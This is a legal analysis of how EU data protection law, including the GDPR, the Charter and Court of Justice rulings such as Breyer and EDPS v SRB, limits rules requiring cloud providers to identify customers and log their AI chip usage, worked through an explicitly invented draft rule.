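# European data protection law as a constraint on compute monitoring

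## Compute monitoring rules and the European law that applies to them

Compute monitoring means tracking who uses large amounts of computing power for artificial intelligence, and how much they use. Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. A data centre of that size is expensive to build, so many developers rent the chips from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The cloud company knows who pays the bill and how many chips are running. Several researchers have suggested that governments should require it to verify its customers' identities, which banks call "know your customer" (KYC), and to keep usage logs that record who ran each job, when, on how many chips and for how long.

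In the European Union, a rule of this kind would be subject to privacy and data protection law at several levels. The Court of Justice of the European Union, whose reading of that law binds every national court, has not ruled on compute monitoring, but it has ruled many times on the records that telephone and internet companies keep about their customers. Anyone drafting a compute rule has to reason by analogy from those cases, which are weaker support than a ruling on compute monitoring would be.

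### Why regulators might want the records

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) argues that enforcement is difficult because governments learn about advanced AI largely from what developers choose to report, and developers have growing reasons to obscure it. Chips are easier to monitor because they are physical and countable, and only a few companies own large numbers of them. A cloud company could therefore act as an intermediary between developers and governments, much as a bank does when it reports suspicious payments.

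Records would have several uses in this scheme. A government could use aggregated figures to see where AI development is heading. Identity checks would link an account to a real company. After an accident or a crime, investigators could work out who had trained or run the system. This last use is the closest to policing, and Heim and colleagues compare it to the record-keeping required of banks and telecoms companies for law enforcement. The comparison with telecoms is awkward in Europe, because in 2014 the Court annulled the EU directive that required telecoms companies to keep such records, in *Digital Rights Ireland*.

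Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a model can become much more capable after training when its user gives it more computing power to work through a problem or builds better software around it. Safety tests before release can miss those gains. Monitoring the cloud for unusual surges of use might catch some of them, though the group doubts that dangerous use would stand out from ordinary heavy use. It also reports that critics have judged KYC for cloud companies incompatible with privacy rules, and that the legal feasibility of the whole approach "has yet to be investigated in depth". The shift from monitoring training to monitoring use matters in European law because looking for misuse of finished models means watching far more people, most of whom have done nothing unusual, than looking for giant training runs, which affects only a few very large customers.

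### What a cloud provider can see

Much of the information already exists. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of large and small providers. They then sorted the records by type, and the table uses their categories. A cluster is a group of linked machines, and telemetry means technical readings from chips or servers.

| Record | Examples | Do providers hold it now? | Use for oversight | Can customers disguise it? |
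|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer information | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses, access times, device identifiers | Yes | Verifying identity | Yes, they can fake much of it |
| Billing records | Type of hardware, hours of use | Yes | Estimating total computation; recognising large training runs | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster telemetry | Power draw, network traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | As for billing records, in finer detail | In part, probably at a cost in speed |
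| Chip telemetry | Utilisation of processor cores and memory | Some do | As for cluster telemetry | In part, probably at a cost in speed |
| Customer code and data | Software, training data, training settings | No; the systems normally prevent providers from inspecting it | Checking what a model is and what went into it | Would depend on verification tools still in development |

Besides names and addresses, the records in the top row may include telephone numbers, copies of government identity documents, login locations, and cookies that describe the websites customers visited earlier. Customers can also falsify these records most easily. Billing records reveal much less about a person's life and are very hard to fake. The records that intrude most on individuals are therefore the least reliable when taken alone, which makes collecting them harder to defend.

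Billing records go a long way towards the number that most AI rules care about, which is the total of calculations in a training run. The sum is simple:

operations = chips × seconds × top speed of each chip × utilisation

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 30 days, and each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full speed, the chips could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in total. If telemetry shows average utilisation of 40%, the estimate falls to about 1.0 × 10²⁵. Without telemetry, the provider can still calculate the upper limit, even if it doesn't know what the customer was running. The calculation uses no names or IP addresses, which are needed only to identify who rented the chips.

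Telemetry can also help show what kind of work chips were doing. In one study cited by Heim and colleagues, a classifier trained on chip readings distinguished AI jobs across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. In such studies, researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, under more controlled conditions than those in a commercial data centre, and nobody was trying to deceive the classifier. Even a 5% error rate could be too high if each error means that a regulator receives a customer's name.

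Cloud providers cannot see their customers' code or data. They sell confidentiality as part of their service, and some offer "confidential computing", in which the hardware itself blocks the provider's access. The same technique might one day let a customer prove a fact about a job, such as which model it ran, without revealing the rest. Until then, providers can only observe jobs from the outside, though Heim and colleagues warn that certain technical readings could themselves expose details of a customer's data.

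### The proposals

Egan and Heim (2023) proposed the first detailed scheme to the US government in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They credit Microsoft and other researchers with suggesting the idea earlier. American export controls restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet, and cloud companies had no duty to find out who was renting.

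Their answer was to begin identity checks only when a customer's total computation reached roughly the amount used to train the largest models of the day, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. This threshold would have covered a handful of models in 2023, and more each year as training runs grew. Above it, the provider would collect the company's registration papers and the names of its directors and board members. For key staff and the people who ultimately own or control the company, it would also record date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number. The provider would ask what the computing power was for and monitor in broad terms whether actual use matched the answer, but it would not look at code or data. It would also report customers who fitted a government's "high-risk" profile. Possible warning signs include IP addresses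 in a country of concern and directors with links to that country's research institutions.

Customers can evade a threshold by splitting their activity into smaller parts. When American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers split their money into smaller sums. An AI developer could do the same by dividing a project among several accounts or cloud companies. Egan and Heim would therefore have providers monitor use continuously, so that they notice customers approaching the threshold, and exchange information with one another. The main pressure towards a broader rule, under which providers identify and log everybody from the start, comes from this need to measure use below the threshold in order to catch everyone who crosses it.

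Later proposals go further. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments be able to stop training runs above an agreed size anywhere in the world. Chips, components and users would be traced from the factory to the data centre. Buyers' identities would be checked at the point of sale, and compute logs would be reviewed afterwards. The two depend on each other, since a log that reveals a forbidden training run is of little use if nobody can tell who ran it. The aim has also changed, from learning who is at the frontier to preventing certain models from existing. This affects the legal analysis because, under European law, what a rule may collect depends on the purpose it serves.

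None of these papers analyzes European law in detail. Heim and colleagues leave the international legal questions to others, but suggest that the difficulty is smaller than it looks because very large customers are companies and the EU's data protection rules protect individuals. This is partly right, since the number of chips a company rents is usually information about the company. But an owner's home address and an engineer's login records are information about individuals.

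### EU rules on computing power so far

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and manage its risks. The Commission may revise the threshold without a new law. Al Ramiah and colleagues consider this flexibility essential because developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computation.

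All of these duties fall on the company that develops the model. A cloud company that only rents out the chips does not have to count its customers' operations for this threshold or tell anyone that a customer has passed it. The AI Act uses the word "provider" for the developer. From here on, "provider" means the cloud company, as it does in proposals for compute monitoring.

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, proposed on 3 June 2026, would speed up the building of data centres, with the goal of tripling EU capacity in five to seven years, and reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. It would have been an obvious place for a monitoring duty, but none of its articles obliges cloud providers to identify their customers or log what those customers run. By contrast, Heim and colleagues report that the US Department of Commerce proposed in early 2024 requiring American cloud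 companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers.

Some of its provisions sound closer to monitoring than they are. Article 15 would have the Commission track the computing capacity available in the EU, the demand for data centres and the gap between the two. These are totals, so the Commission would not need customers' names. Articles 16 to 28 would create four levels of assurance for cloud services sold to public bodies, based on criteria such as the risk that a foreign government could reach the data or interrupt the service. National authorities could demand information from a cloud company and inspect its premises, but the purpose would be to check the company's claims about its service. The articles on "frontier AI" deal with giving computing time to selected European projects.

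In the proposal, the European Commission says that three companies from outside the EU control over 70% of the European cloud market, and that foreign laws compelling access to data may conflict with fundamental rights in the EU. A European logging duty would therefore create many new records, most of them held by companies that another government can also compel to hand them over.

EU energy rules are the closest thing to an existing duty to report on the machines themselves. Heim and colleagues note that data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report their power consumption, data traffic and similar statistics. The reports cover the facility but not its customers.

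### The layers of law

The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union has the same legal rank as the EU treaties, the highest in EU law. Article 7 protects private life, the home and communications, and Article 8 protects personal data. Anyone who handles personal data must do so fairly, for specified purposes, and with the person's consent or another basis in law. People have a right to see and correct data about themselves, and an independent authority must supervise compliance.

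Neither right is absolute. Article 52(1) permits a limitation that is provided for by law, leaves the essence of the right intact, is necessary, and genuinely serves a recognised public interest or protects the rights of others. Lawyers use the term "proportionality" for the balance between the gain and the intrusion. The Charter binds the EU's institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. An EU regulation that breaches the Charter is invalid, and national courts must set aside a national law that conflicts with it.

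The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) ranks below the Charter and has governed most handling of personal data in the EU since 2018. Personal data are any information about an identifiable living person, and even storing them counts as handling. The controller is the person or body that decides why and how to handle the data, and is responsible for that handling. A processor handles data on the controller's instructions. A cloud company is often a processor for the files a customer uploads and a controller for its own billing records about that customer.

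To process personal data, a controller needs a lawful basis under at least one of the six grounds in Article 6, which include consent, a contract and a legal obligation. It must also follow the principles in Article 5. Purpose limitation bars the controller from using data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected them for. Data minimisation limits collection to what that purpose needs. Storage limitation allows the controller to keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires. The controller must also keep the data accurate and secure, be open about what it does with them, and be able to prove that it complies.

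How far a monitoring rule can depart from the GDPR depends on whether the EU or a member state adopts it. A new EU regulation would have the same rank as the GDPR and could adapt some of its provisions for compute records. A national statute ranks lower and may depart from the GDPR only where the GDPR allows it. Neither may depart from the Charter, and because Article 8 of the Charter requires data to be processed for "specified purposes", even the EU legislature cannot simply abolish purpose limitation.

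A separate law for telecoms, the e-Privacy Directive of 2002, protects the confidentiality of communications and of traffic data, such as who contacted whom and when. It lets member states make exceptions for aims such as fighting crime, and many of the Court's rulings on data retention interpret those exceptions. A company that rents out chips does not ordinarily carry messages for the public, so the directive probably does not cover its usage logs, in which case the rulings apply to them by analogy at most. However, the European Commission observed in explaining its June proposal that some cloud companies also operate communications networks and fall within EU telecoms law, though they have not had to follow it so far.

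The Law Enforcement Directive, adopted in 2016, covers the police, prosecutors and similar authorities when they handle personal data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes. The GDPR therefore applies to a usage log while the cloud company stores it, and the directive applies to the copy that the police obtain. If the copy goes instead to an AI regulator with no role in criminal justice, the GDPR still applies.

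### An invented draft rule

The draft rule below is an invented example, included to make the legal tests easier to follow. It is not taken from any bill or published proposal.

(a) A provider must verify the identity of every customer that rents AI chips, and of that customer's owners.

(b) For every job, the provider must log the account, the IP address, the time, the number of chips and their utilisation.

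(c) The provider must keep all of these records for five years.

(d) The provider must give regulators and the police access to the records on request.

Each part of the draft rule resembles something that researchers have suggested or other industries already do, but without the limits. Part (a) is the KYC scheme Egan and Heim proposed without its threshold, which a legislator might drop because customers can split their projects to stay below it. Part (b) adds an IP address to figures that mostly come from billing and maintenance. The five years in part (c) match the period for which EU law requires banks to keep customer records. Part (d) gives any law enforcement officer access to all the records, without requiring court approval, suspicion or a link to a particular offence. Heim and colleagues suggested instead that regulators could see broad usage figures on request, while detailed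 records would stay confidential unless enforcement or legal proceedings required them.

The rule also has no size threshold. It covers both a company that trains a model on 10,000 chips for a month and a doctoral student who rents one chip for an afternoon. The provider would have to verify the student's identity, record the address she connected from and how heavily she used the chip, and keep these records for the police until well after she graduated.

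## Which compute records are personal data

The GDPR applies to a record only if it is personal data, which Article 4(1) defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A natural person is a human being, as distinct from a legal person such as a company. The GDPR does not require the provider to have a lawful basis for keeping other records, or limit how long it can keep them.

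Most records about large customers may well fall outside the GDPR because, as Heim and colleagues pointed out, those customers are companies. According to Recital 14, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, the regulation "does not cover the processing of personal data which concerns legal persons". A monitoring rule with a high threshold could use mostly company names and chip totals, and the GDPR would barely apply to it. Companies could still invoke trade secret protection, or the general principle of EU law against arbitrary demands by public authorities.

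The draft rule is harder to defend this way. It has no threshold, and it asks for owners' identities and IP addresses.

### The people behind a company account

A freelance developer who trades under her own name is legally the same person as her business, so her invoices and chip-hours are information about her. The same is true of a doctoral student who rents a chip with her own card rather than through her university's account.

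A company's name can also identify a person. In *Volker und Markus Schecke* (2010), a German farming partnership challenged EU rules that required authorities to publish online the names of farm subsidy recipients and the sums they received. The Court held that a legal person can rely on Articles 7 and 8 of the Charter only if its official title identifies one or more natural persons, as this partnership's did. It struck down the publication rules for individuals but upheld them for legal persons, partly because having to check whether each company's name identified someone would burden the authorities unreasonably. A legislator could use the same argument to treat all company names alike in a compute register. But the case concerned the Charter, and under Recital 14 the GDPR does not cover a company's name. It is therefore uncertain whether the GDPR protects a name like Maria Keller AI GmbH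 (an invented example).

In *L.H. v Ministerstvo zdravotnictví* (2025), the Court held that information identifying the people who represent a company is personal data. Someone had asked the Czech health ministry who signed the contracts and certificates for its COVID-19 tests. The ministry released the certificates but blacked out the signatories' names, signatures and positions. The Czech court was inclined to think that these details concerned the companies and fell under Recital 14. The Court disagreed, because the recital refers to the name and contact details of the company, not of the people who act for it. It made no difference that they had signed as part of their job. The Court left the Czech judges to check whether the remaining contact details led to an identifiable person. On that test, the GDPR would cover an email address containing a manager's name, but usually not a general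 office address.

The GDPR therefore covers the data a KYC file holds on directors and contact persons, and almost certainly the data on the individuals who own the customer. Weinhold Legal's *Legal Update* (2024) describes a case in which the Court applied the GDPR to a shareholder's details in the Bulgarian company register. A KYC file would typically hold more than that on an owner, including a date of birth and a home address.

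The definition of personal data covers opinions as well as facts. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court found that an examiner's comments on an exam script were information about both the candidate and the examiner. If a provider marks a director as "high-risk", that label is personal data about the director. By analogy, the written reasons for the label are probably also personal data about the compliance officer who wrote them.

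Usage logs can reveal more about a company's staff than a KYC file does, because engineers often log in under their own accounts. Suppose a row shows that an engineer started a job on 512 chips at 2:14 a.m. from her home connection. Her employer is the customer, but the row also records when and where she worked. The Court has confirmed that information relates to a person if any one of its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. The number of chips arguably meets this test too, since the provider keeps the log partly so that investigators can find out who ran a job. If the provider deletes the engineer's login and IP address and leaves the company's name as the only identifier, the same figures describe the company.

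### IP addresses and serial numbers

Some fields contain a number but no name, and it is hard to decide whether anyone could realistically use the number to identify a person. The leading case is *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016). Breyer, a German privacy campaigner, sued over federal government websites that logged every visit, including the page, any search terms, the time and the visitor's IP address. His address was dynamic, meaning his internet provider assigned him a new one for each connection. The government could not identify him from the address, but the provider could.

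The German court described two approaches. On an "objective" approach, an address is personal data for everyone as soon as anyone can identify the user. On a "relative" approach, it is personal data only for those who can identify the user without disproportionate effort. The Court considered what the website operator could do, including with help from others. The address was personal data for the operator if it had, in the words of the Court's press release, "the legal means" to identify the visitor with the internet company's information. Having those means was enough, even if the operator had no name and might never ask for one. German law seemed to provide them, because after a cyberattack the operator could turn to the authorities, who could obtain the name.

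A means of identification does not count if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant in practice.

Because its customers log in and pay, a cloud provider can usually match an IP address to an account without help from an internet company, which the German government could not do. If the customer is an individual, the address is then personal data. Whether a corporate customer's address is personal data depends on the connection. An address that hundreds of employees share through the office network may identify only the company, while the address of an engineer's home connection may identify her. The Court's data retention rulings address the separate question of how serious an intrusion it is to keep such addresses.

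Serial numbers raise a similar problem because they identify things rather than people. In the *Scania* case (C-319/22, 2023), a German trade association wanted the truck maker to give independent repairers and parts dealers access to vehicle data, including vehicle identification numbers. The Court held that such a number is not personal data in itself, but becomes personal data for someone who can reasonably link it to an individual, for example through a registration certificate that shows both the number and the holder's name.

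The Court has not ruled on whether the serial number of an AI chip is personal data, but the comparison with vehicles gives fairly clear answers. When a manufacturer sells 20,000 chips to a cloud company, the serial numbers can be traced to that company. Once the chips are in a data centre, a serial number alone cannot be traced to a particular customer, since one chip may serve several in a day. A serial number combined with a time can be traced to an account through the provider's scheduling records. The closest match to a car is a chip that a researcher buys and keeps under her desk. If a government set up a register of chip buyers, as proposals to trace chips from factory to data centre might require, the register would link her to the chip as a registration certificate links a person to a vehicle, and the chip's serial number would be personal data for anyone with access to the register.

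*Scania* also affects whoever passes the number on. In a later judgment, *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court explained that impersonal data become personal for recipients who can identify someone from them and, "indirectly", for the controller who supplied them. A chip maker that sent serial numbers to the keeper of such a register would therefore have to treat the numbers of chips bought by individuals as personal data when it sent them, even if it could not identify the buyers.

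### Coded figures for a regulator

As a compromise, the provider could keep the names and send the regulator only coded rows, such as "customer 7F3A, 512 chips, nine hours". The GDPR calls this pseudonymisation, which means replacing whatever identifies a person with a code and keeping the key separately and securely. *EDPS v SRB* is the Court's most detailed ruling on what pseudonymisation achieves.

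The dispute followed the collapse of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU authority for failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they were owed compensation. It gave some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte under alphanumeric codes and kept the key linking the codes to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte might receive their data. The SRB replied that Deloitte could not identify anybody.

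The Court held that coded data are not always personal data for everyone who holds them. The data remained personal for the SRB, which had the key. They might not be personal for Deloitte, but only if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the authors in other ways, such as by cross-checking with other information. The SRB still lost on its duty to inform. That duty arises when the controller collects the data, so the Court judged identifiability from the SRB's side and at that moment. The Court sent the case back to the General Court, the EU's lower court, to decide another part of the dispute. The case concerned the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but the Court interprets that regulation's definition of personal data in the same way as the GDPR's.

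By analogy, the compute records stay personal data for a cloud provider to the extent that they concern identifiable people. The provider must tell those people that a regulator may receive their data, even if the regulator will see only codes. The GDPR makes an exception for authorities that receive data in a particular inquiry, but a routine monthly report on every customer would hardly qualify.

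Whether the coded rows about individuals are personal data for the regulator depends mainly on its powers. Part (d) of the draft rule lets it obtain any record on request, including the names behind the codes. After *Breyer*, the rows would almost certainly be personal data for the regulator, even if it never requested the names. A legislator could instead forbid the regulator to request names or try to work them out. That would support the argument that identification is not reasonably likely, provided the ban worked in practice. The Court has not ruled on a scheme that lets the regulator obtain names only with a court order. *Breyer* suggests that the rows would still be personal data, since the German website operator in that case also had to go through the authorities.

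Someone without the key could still work out whose record a coded row is by cross-checking it against other sources. AI researchers often state in their papers how many chips they used and for how long. A coded row showing 13,824 chip-hours in May could be matched with a paper reporting nine days on 64 chips that month, and the paper has its author's name on it.

The coding can also be weak. IPv4, the older and still common type of IP address, has only 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible values. If a provider disguises addresses with a standard hash function, which turns each input into a fixed-length code, the recipient can hash every possible address in seconds on one fast graphics chip and look up the matches. Mixing a key into the calculation prevents this, as long as the provider keeps the key secret.

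Coding may be the wrong tool for large customers. A monthly total under a company's real name is ordinarily not personal data, whoever holds it, and is more useful to a regulator than a coded row. Coding mostly helps with individuals and small firms, which a threshold would exclude anyway.

### The Digital Omnibus

The definition of personal data may change. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. It would amend Article 4(1) so that information is not personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. Another organisation's ability to identify the person would not be enough to make the information personal data for the first, according to the wording reproduced in Privacy World's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR*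 (2026). A new Article 41a would have let the Commission set criteria for pseudonymisation.

The Commission said it was taking the Court's case law into account, and much of the text resembles *EDPS v SRB*, but it differs on data that someone passes on. The explanatory recital, in the Council of the EU's May compromise text, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), would make such data personal "only for those third parties" who can identify someone. Under *Scania*, such data are indirectly personal for the sender as well. Under the Commission's version, a chip maker that sends serial numbers to a government register could fall outside the GDPR altogether.

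The EDPS and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, opposed the change. According to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, they argued that a definition should state what personal data are, and that the Commission should not decide what stops being personal after pseudonymisation. Berjon objected in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* (2026) that large amounts of advertising data would formally stop being personal, leaving hostile states free to exploit them. The D9+ business federations (2026), from eleven member states, supported the change. When the Council, which represents the member states' governments, circulated a draft in February without the new definition, the federations urged it to reconsider.

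The Council's negotiating position of 21 October 2026 keeps the current definition of personal data and adds wording on pseudonymisation and on when a person is identifiable, as The Brussels Times reported in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, still calls the result a "relative definition". That is defensible, since the wording of Article 4(1) stays the same and the Court already reads it in a partly relative way. In earlier Council drafts, a new Article 29a would move parts of two GDPR recitals on identifiability and pseudonymisation into the binding text. It would also ask the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on pseudonymisation and anonymisation, within 12 months of the law taking effect according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus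 Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

The European Parliament has not adopted a position, and negotiations cannot start until it does. Rijo counts more than 1,000 amendments in Parliament. Rudl expects Parliament's position in February and reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Until the institutions agree, anyone drafting a compute rule has to work with the current definition of personal data and the Court's reading of it.

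### Who answers for the data

A cloud provider is normally only a processor of the data inside a customer's workload. For instance, if a hospital rents chips to train a model on patient scans, the hospital is the controller of the scans.

For records that a monitoring rule requires, however, the provider is normally the controller, because the law sets their purpose and the provider must create and keep them. The hospital has not asked for the log and cannot have it deleted. The provider could argue that it remains a processor, since the GDPR allows a processor to depart from its customer's instructions when the law requires it. That argument is weak because it would leave the hospital responsible for records it does not control, but the Court has not ruled on it in this setting. A legislator can avoid the dispute, because the GDPR allows a law that determines the purposes and means of processing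 to name the controller as well.

As controller, a compute provider would have to inform the people in its logs, keep the data secure and answer requests for access. An engineer at a customer company could ask the provider directly for the entries about her. A regulator or police force that obtains a copy of the logs becomes the controller of that copy.

The table sorts the draft rule's fields on this basis. "Ruling" means the Court has decided the point or one very close to it, and "analogy" means the answer comes from extending a ruling to compute records.

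| Field in the draft rule | Customer is a company | Customer is an individual | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's name | Usually not personal data; uncertain if the name identifies a person | Personal data | Recital 14; ruling |
| Names of directors and contacts, if collected for the identity check | Personal data | Does not arise | Ruling (*L.H.*) |
| Owners' identities | Personal data if the owner is a human being | Personal data | Ruling on shareholders; analogy for other owners |
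| Account | Not personal data if the whole company shares it; personal data if it belongs to one employee | Personal data | Analogy |
| IP address | Personal data if it leads to one employee | Personal data | Analogy (*Breyer*) |
| Time, number of chips and utilisation, next to a person's login or IP address | Personal data | Personal data | Analogy |
| Time, number of chips and utilisation, next to a company's name only | Usually not personal data | Does not arise | Recital 14 |
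| Coded copy of the log, held by a regulator that can obtain the names | Personal data where a row concerns an identifiable employee | Personal data | Analogy (*Breyer*, *EDPS v SRB*) |

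## Lawful basis for customer checks and usage logs

A provider needs a lawful basis under Article 6(1) GDPR for every purpose for which it uses personal data. The article lists six: consent, contract, legal obligation, vital interests, public task and legitimate interests. Thomas Helbing notes in *Legal Bases for Processing (Article 6 GDPR)* that the list is closed, so national law cannot add a seventh. One row of a usage log may need more than one basis, because the provider might use it both to bill the customer and to answer a regulator.

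The leading case on most of these grounds is *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023). The German competition authority had prohibited Meta from combining people's Facebook data with data about their use of other websites and apps unless they consented. A German court then asked the Court of Justice which grounds in Article 6 could justify the practice. The case concerns a social network, but the wording the Court interpreted applies to every controller, so the analogy with a cloud provider is fairly close. The vital interests ground does not fit routine record-keeping, because it is meant for threats to someone's life or health.

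### Consent and contract

Consent must be freely given, and the person can withdraw it at any time. In *Meta*, the Court held that users who refuse processing that the service does not need must not have to give up the service altogether. The company may have to offer them an equivalent version without that processing, for an appropriate fee if necessary. The draft rule would require providers to log every job, so they could not offer such a version. Consent would also be useless for enforcement, because a customer who planned to misuse the chips could withdraw it. A company cannot consent on behalf of its engineers either, and an engineer whose employer asks her to agree is rarely free to refuse.

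The contract ground covers more, but only what the service requires. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, Judgment of 4 July 2023, C-252/21, Meta Platforms/Bundeskartellamt*, the processing must be "objectively indispensable" to a purpose that forms an integral part of the service. A provider that charges a doctoral student by the hour has to know who she is, how many chips she rented and for how long. Keeping her IP address for five years in case the police ask is not indispensable, because the provider can supply the chips without it.

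The ground also applies only to a contract "to which the data subject is party" (Article 6). When a company rents the chips, its directors and engineers are not parties, so the provider usually has to rely on legitimate interests even for the email address of the engineer who manages the account.

### Legal obligation

Article 6(1)(c) allows processing that is necessary for compliance with a legal obligation on the controller. It is the natural ground for a mandatory monitoring rule, but Thomas Helbing's *Legal Obligation (Article 6(1)(c) GDPR)* describes it as a gateway to another law, which has to do the actual work of justifying the processing. Article 6(3) sets conditions for that other law:

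- It must be EU law or the law of a member state to which the controller is subject. A demand made under US law alone does not qualify.
- It must determine the purpose of the processing.
- It must meet an objective of public interest and be proportionate to its legitimate aim.

The obligation must also be clear and precise, as Bird & Bird's *Lawfulness of processing and further processing* explains, citing the GDPR's recitals. It does not always have to be an act of parliament, but people must be able to foresee how it will apply to them. A regulator's letter encouraging cloud companies to "keep good records" would not be enough.

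The draft rule specifies what data the provider must collect and how long to keep it, but it doesn't state a purpose. The records might be for estimating national AI capacity, enforcing export controls or investigating crimes, and each purpose would require different data. The rule therefore fails Article 6(3), regardless of how the harder question of proportionality is answered. A sentence naming the purpose would fix this defect, but the drafter would then have to show that every field in the log serves that purpose.

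Article 6(3) also lists details that the law may specify, including the types of data, the people concerned, the bodies that may receive the data and the storage period. The GDPR does not require these details, but a drafter would be unwise to omit them, because a court can hardly judge whether a rule is proportionate without knowing whom it covers and who sees the records.

A legislator might prefer a general duty, such as "providers shall take proportionate measures to prevent dangerous uses of compute", and leave the details to the companies. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, imposes such a duty to protect minors. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) accept that this duty can support processing under Article 6(1)(c) if the controller shows that the processing is necessary and proportionate.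 But they advise platforms to avoid age checks that unambiguously identify users online, and not to store a user's age permanently on the basis of that duty alone. By analogy, a general duty to prevent misuse might justify some screening of large customers, but it would be weak support for identifying every customer and keeping a permanent file on each.

Even a precise law provides a lawful basis only for the processing it requires. In *Meta*, the Court limited that basis to processing that is actually necessary for compliance and goes no further than strictly necessary. If the law requires a provider to record the account, time and number of chips, the provider needs another basis for also saving the customer's login location.

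### Public task

Article 6(1)(e), which covers tasks that a controller carries out in the public interest or under official authority, suits the regulator that receives compute records. Like a legal obligation, the task must rest on EU or national law that is proportionate and serves a public interest. The regulator cannot rely on legitimate interests, because Article 6 excludes public authorities from that ground when they perform their tasks. The police need a basis in the national law that implements the Law Enforcement Directive.

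A cloud provider might also claim to perform a public task. Meta tried something similar, citing research for the social good as well as safety and security. The Court left the point to the German judges but thought it unlikely that Meta, a private company with an essentially commercial business, had been entrusted with such a task. A legislator could expressly entrust one to cloud providers, but it would have little reason to do so when it can impose an obligation instead.

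### Legitimate interests

Without a legal duty, a provider that wants to check its customers will normally turn to Article 6(1)(f). The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on this ground, adopted in their final form on 10 November 2026, set out three conditions, all of which the provider must meet and should document before it starts:

1. The provider or a third party pursues a legitimate interest. The interest must be lawful, clearly articulated, and "present and effective".
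2. The processing is necessary, which means that no less intrusive method could reasonably achieve the same result just as effectively.
3. The interests, rights and freedoms of the people concerned do not override the interest pursued.

The Court interpreted the first condition broadly in *Koninklijke Nederlandse Lawn Tennisbond* (*KNLTB*, 2024). The Dutch tennis association had sold members' personal data to two sponsors, one of them a gambling operator, and both used it for advertising. The Dutch data protection authority fined the association, reasoning that a legitimate interest had to be recognised in law. The Court disagreed, ruling that an interest need not appear in any statute and that even a purely commercial one can qualify if it is lawful (Simmons & Simmons, *ECJ rules on commercial interests as legitimate interest*, 2024).

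Even so, the tennis association's sale of the data was not necessarily lawful. The Court observed that the association could have asked its members first, which bears on whether the sale was necessary, and that the national court had to weigh the risk of exposing them to gambling. The EDPB's *One-Stop-Shop case digest on the legal basis of "legitimate interest"* collects decisions by national data protection authorities in cross-border cases. Most of the controllers in it failed at this last stage, the balancing test, according to PPC Land's *EDPB's damning digest*.

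#### Screening large renters for misuse

Suppose a provider has 400 customers that each rent more than 1,000 chips. The provider compares each customer's bills and telemetry with the use declared at signup. If something looks wrong, an employee examines the account's logins and may ask the customer to explain.

The provider has its own interest in keeping stolen cards and cyberattacks off its machines and in enforcing its terms of service. The GDPR's recitals recognise preventing fraud and securing networks as legitimate interests, and in *Breyer* the Court accepted that a website operator may have a legitimate interest in keeping its site running. The provider does not have to wait for an attack. In *Asociaţia de Proprietari bloc M5A-ScaraA*, a 2019 case about security cameras in a Romanian apartment block, the Court held that the interest must not be hypothetical, but did not require anyone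 to have suffered harm already.

The provider should still describe the interest narrowly. The EDPB's consultation draft guidelines (2024) give the example of a neighbourhood watch that installs cameras "for the greater good of society", a purpose the EDPB considered too vague to assess. "Making AI safe" is too vague in the same way. The draft also distinguishes the interests of a particular company or person from those of the whole community, which mainly belong under legal obligation or public task. CIPL (2024), a privacy think tank with corporate members, objected that the draft read the recitals on fraud and security too restrictively, and asked for enough flexibility to pre-empt threats. This objection has some force for AI, because a provider may not know in advance what misuse will look like, but the provider can largely answer it by naming the kinds of misuse it looks for and updating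 the list.

To satisfy the necessity test, the provider can begin with monthly usage totals listed by company name, which are usually not personal data. It then needs to check individual logins only for accounts that stand out. Screening everyone's logins from the start would be hard to defend when the less intrusive method finds the same accounts.

In the balancing test, it helps the provider that it has few customers and that most of the data concern people's professional roles. A company that rents thousands of chips can reasonably expect some questions about them. However, the EDPB's draft warns that mentioning a practice in a privacy notice does not by itself make people expect it. The draft also lists harms that apply to compute: continuous monitoring may discourage legitimate research, and a wrongly excluded customer may have no real alternative, since few companies can rent out chips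 on this scale.

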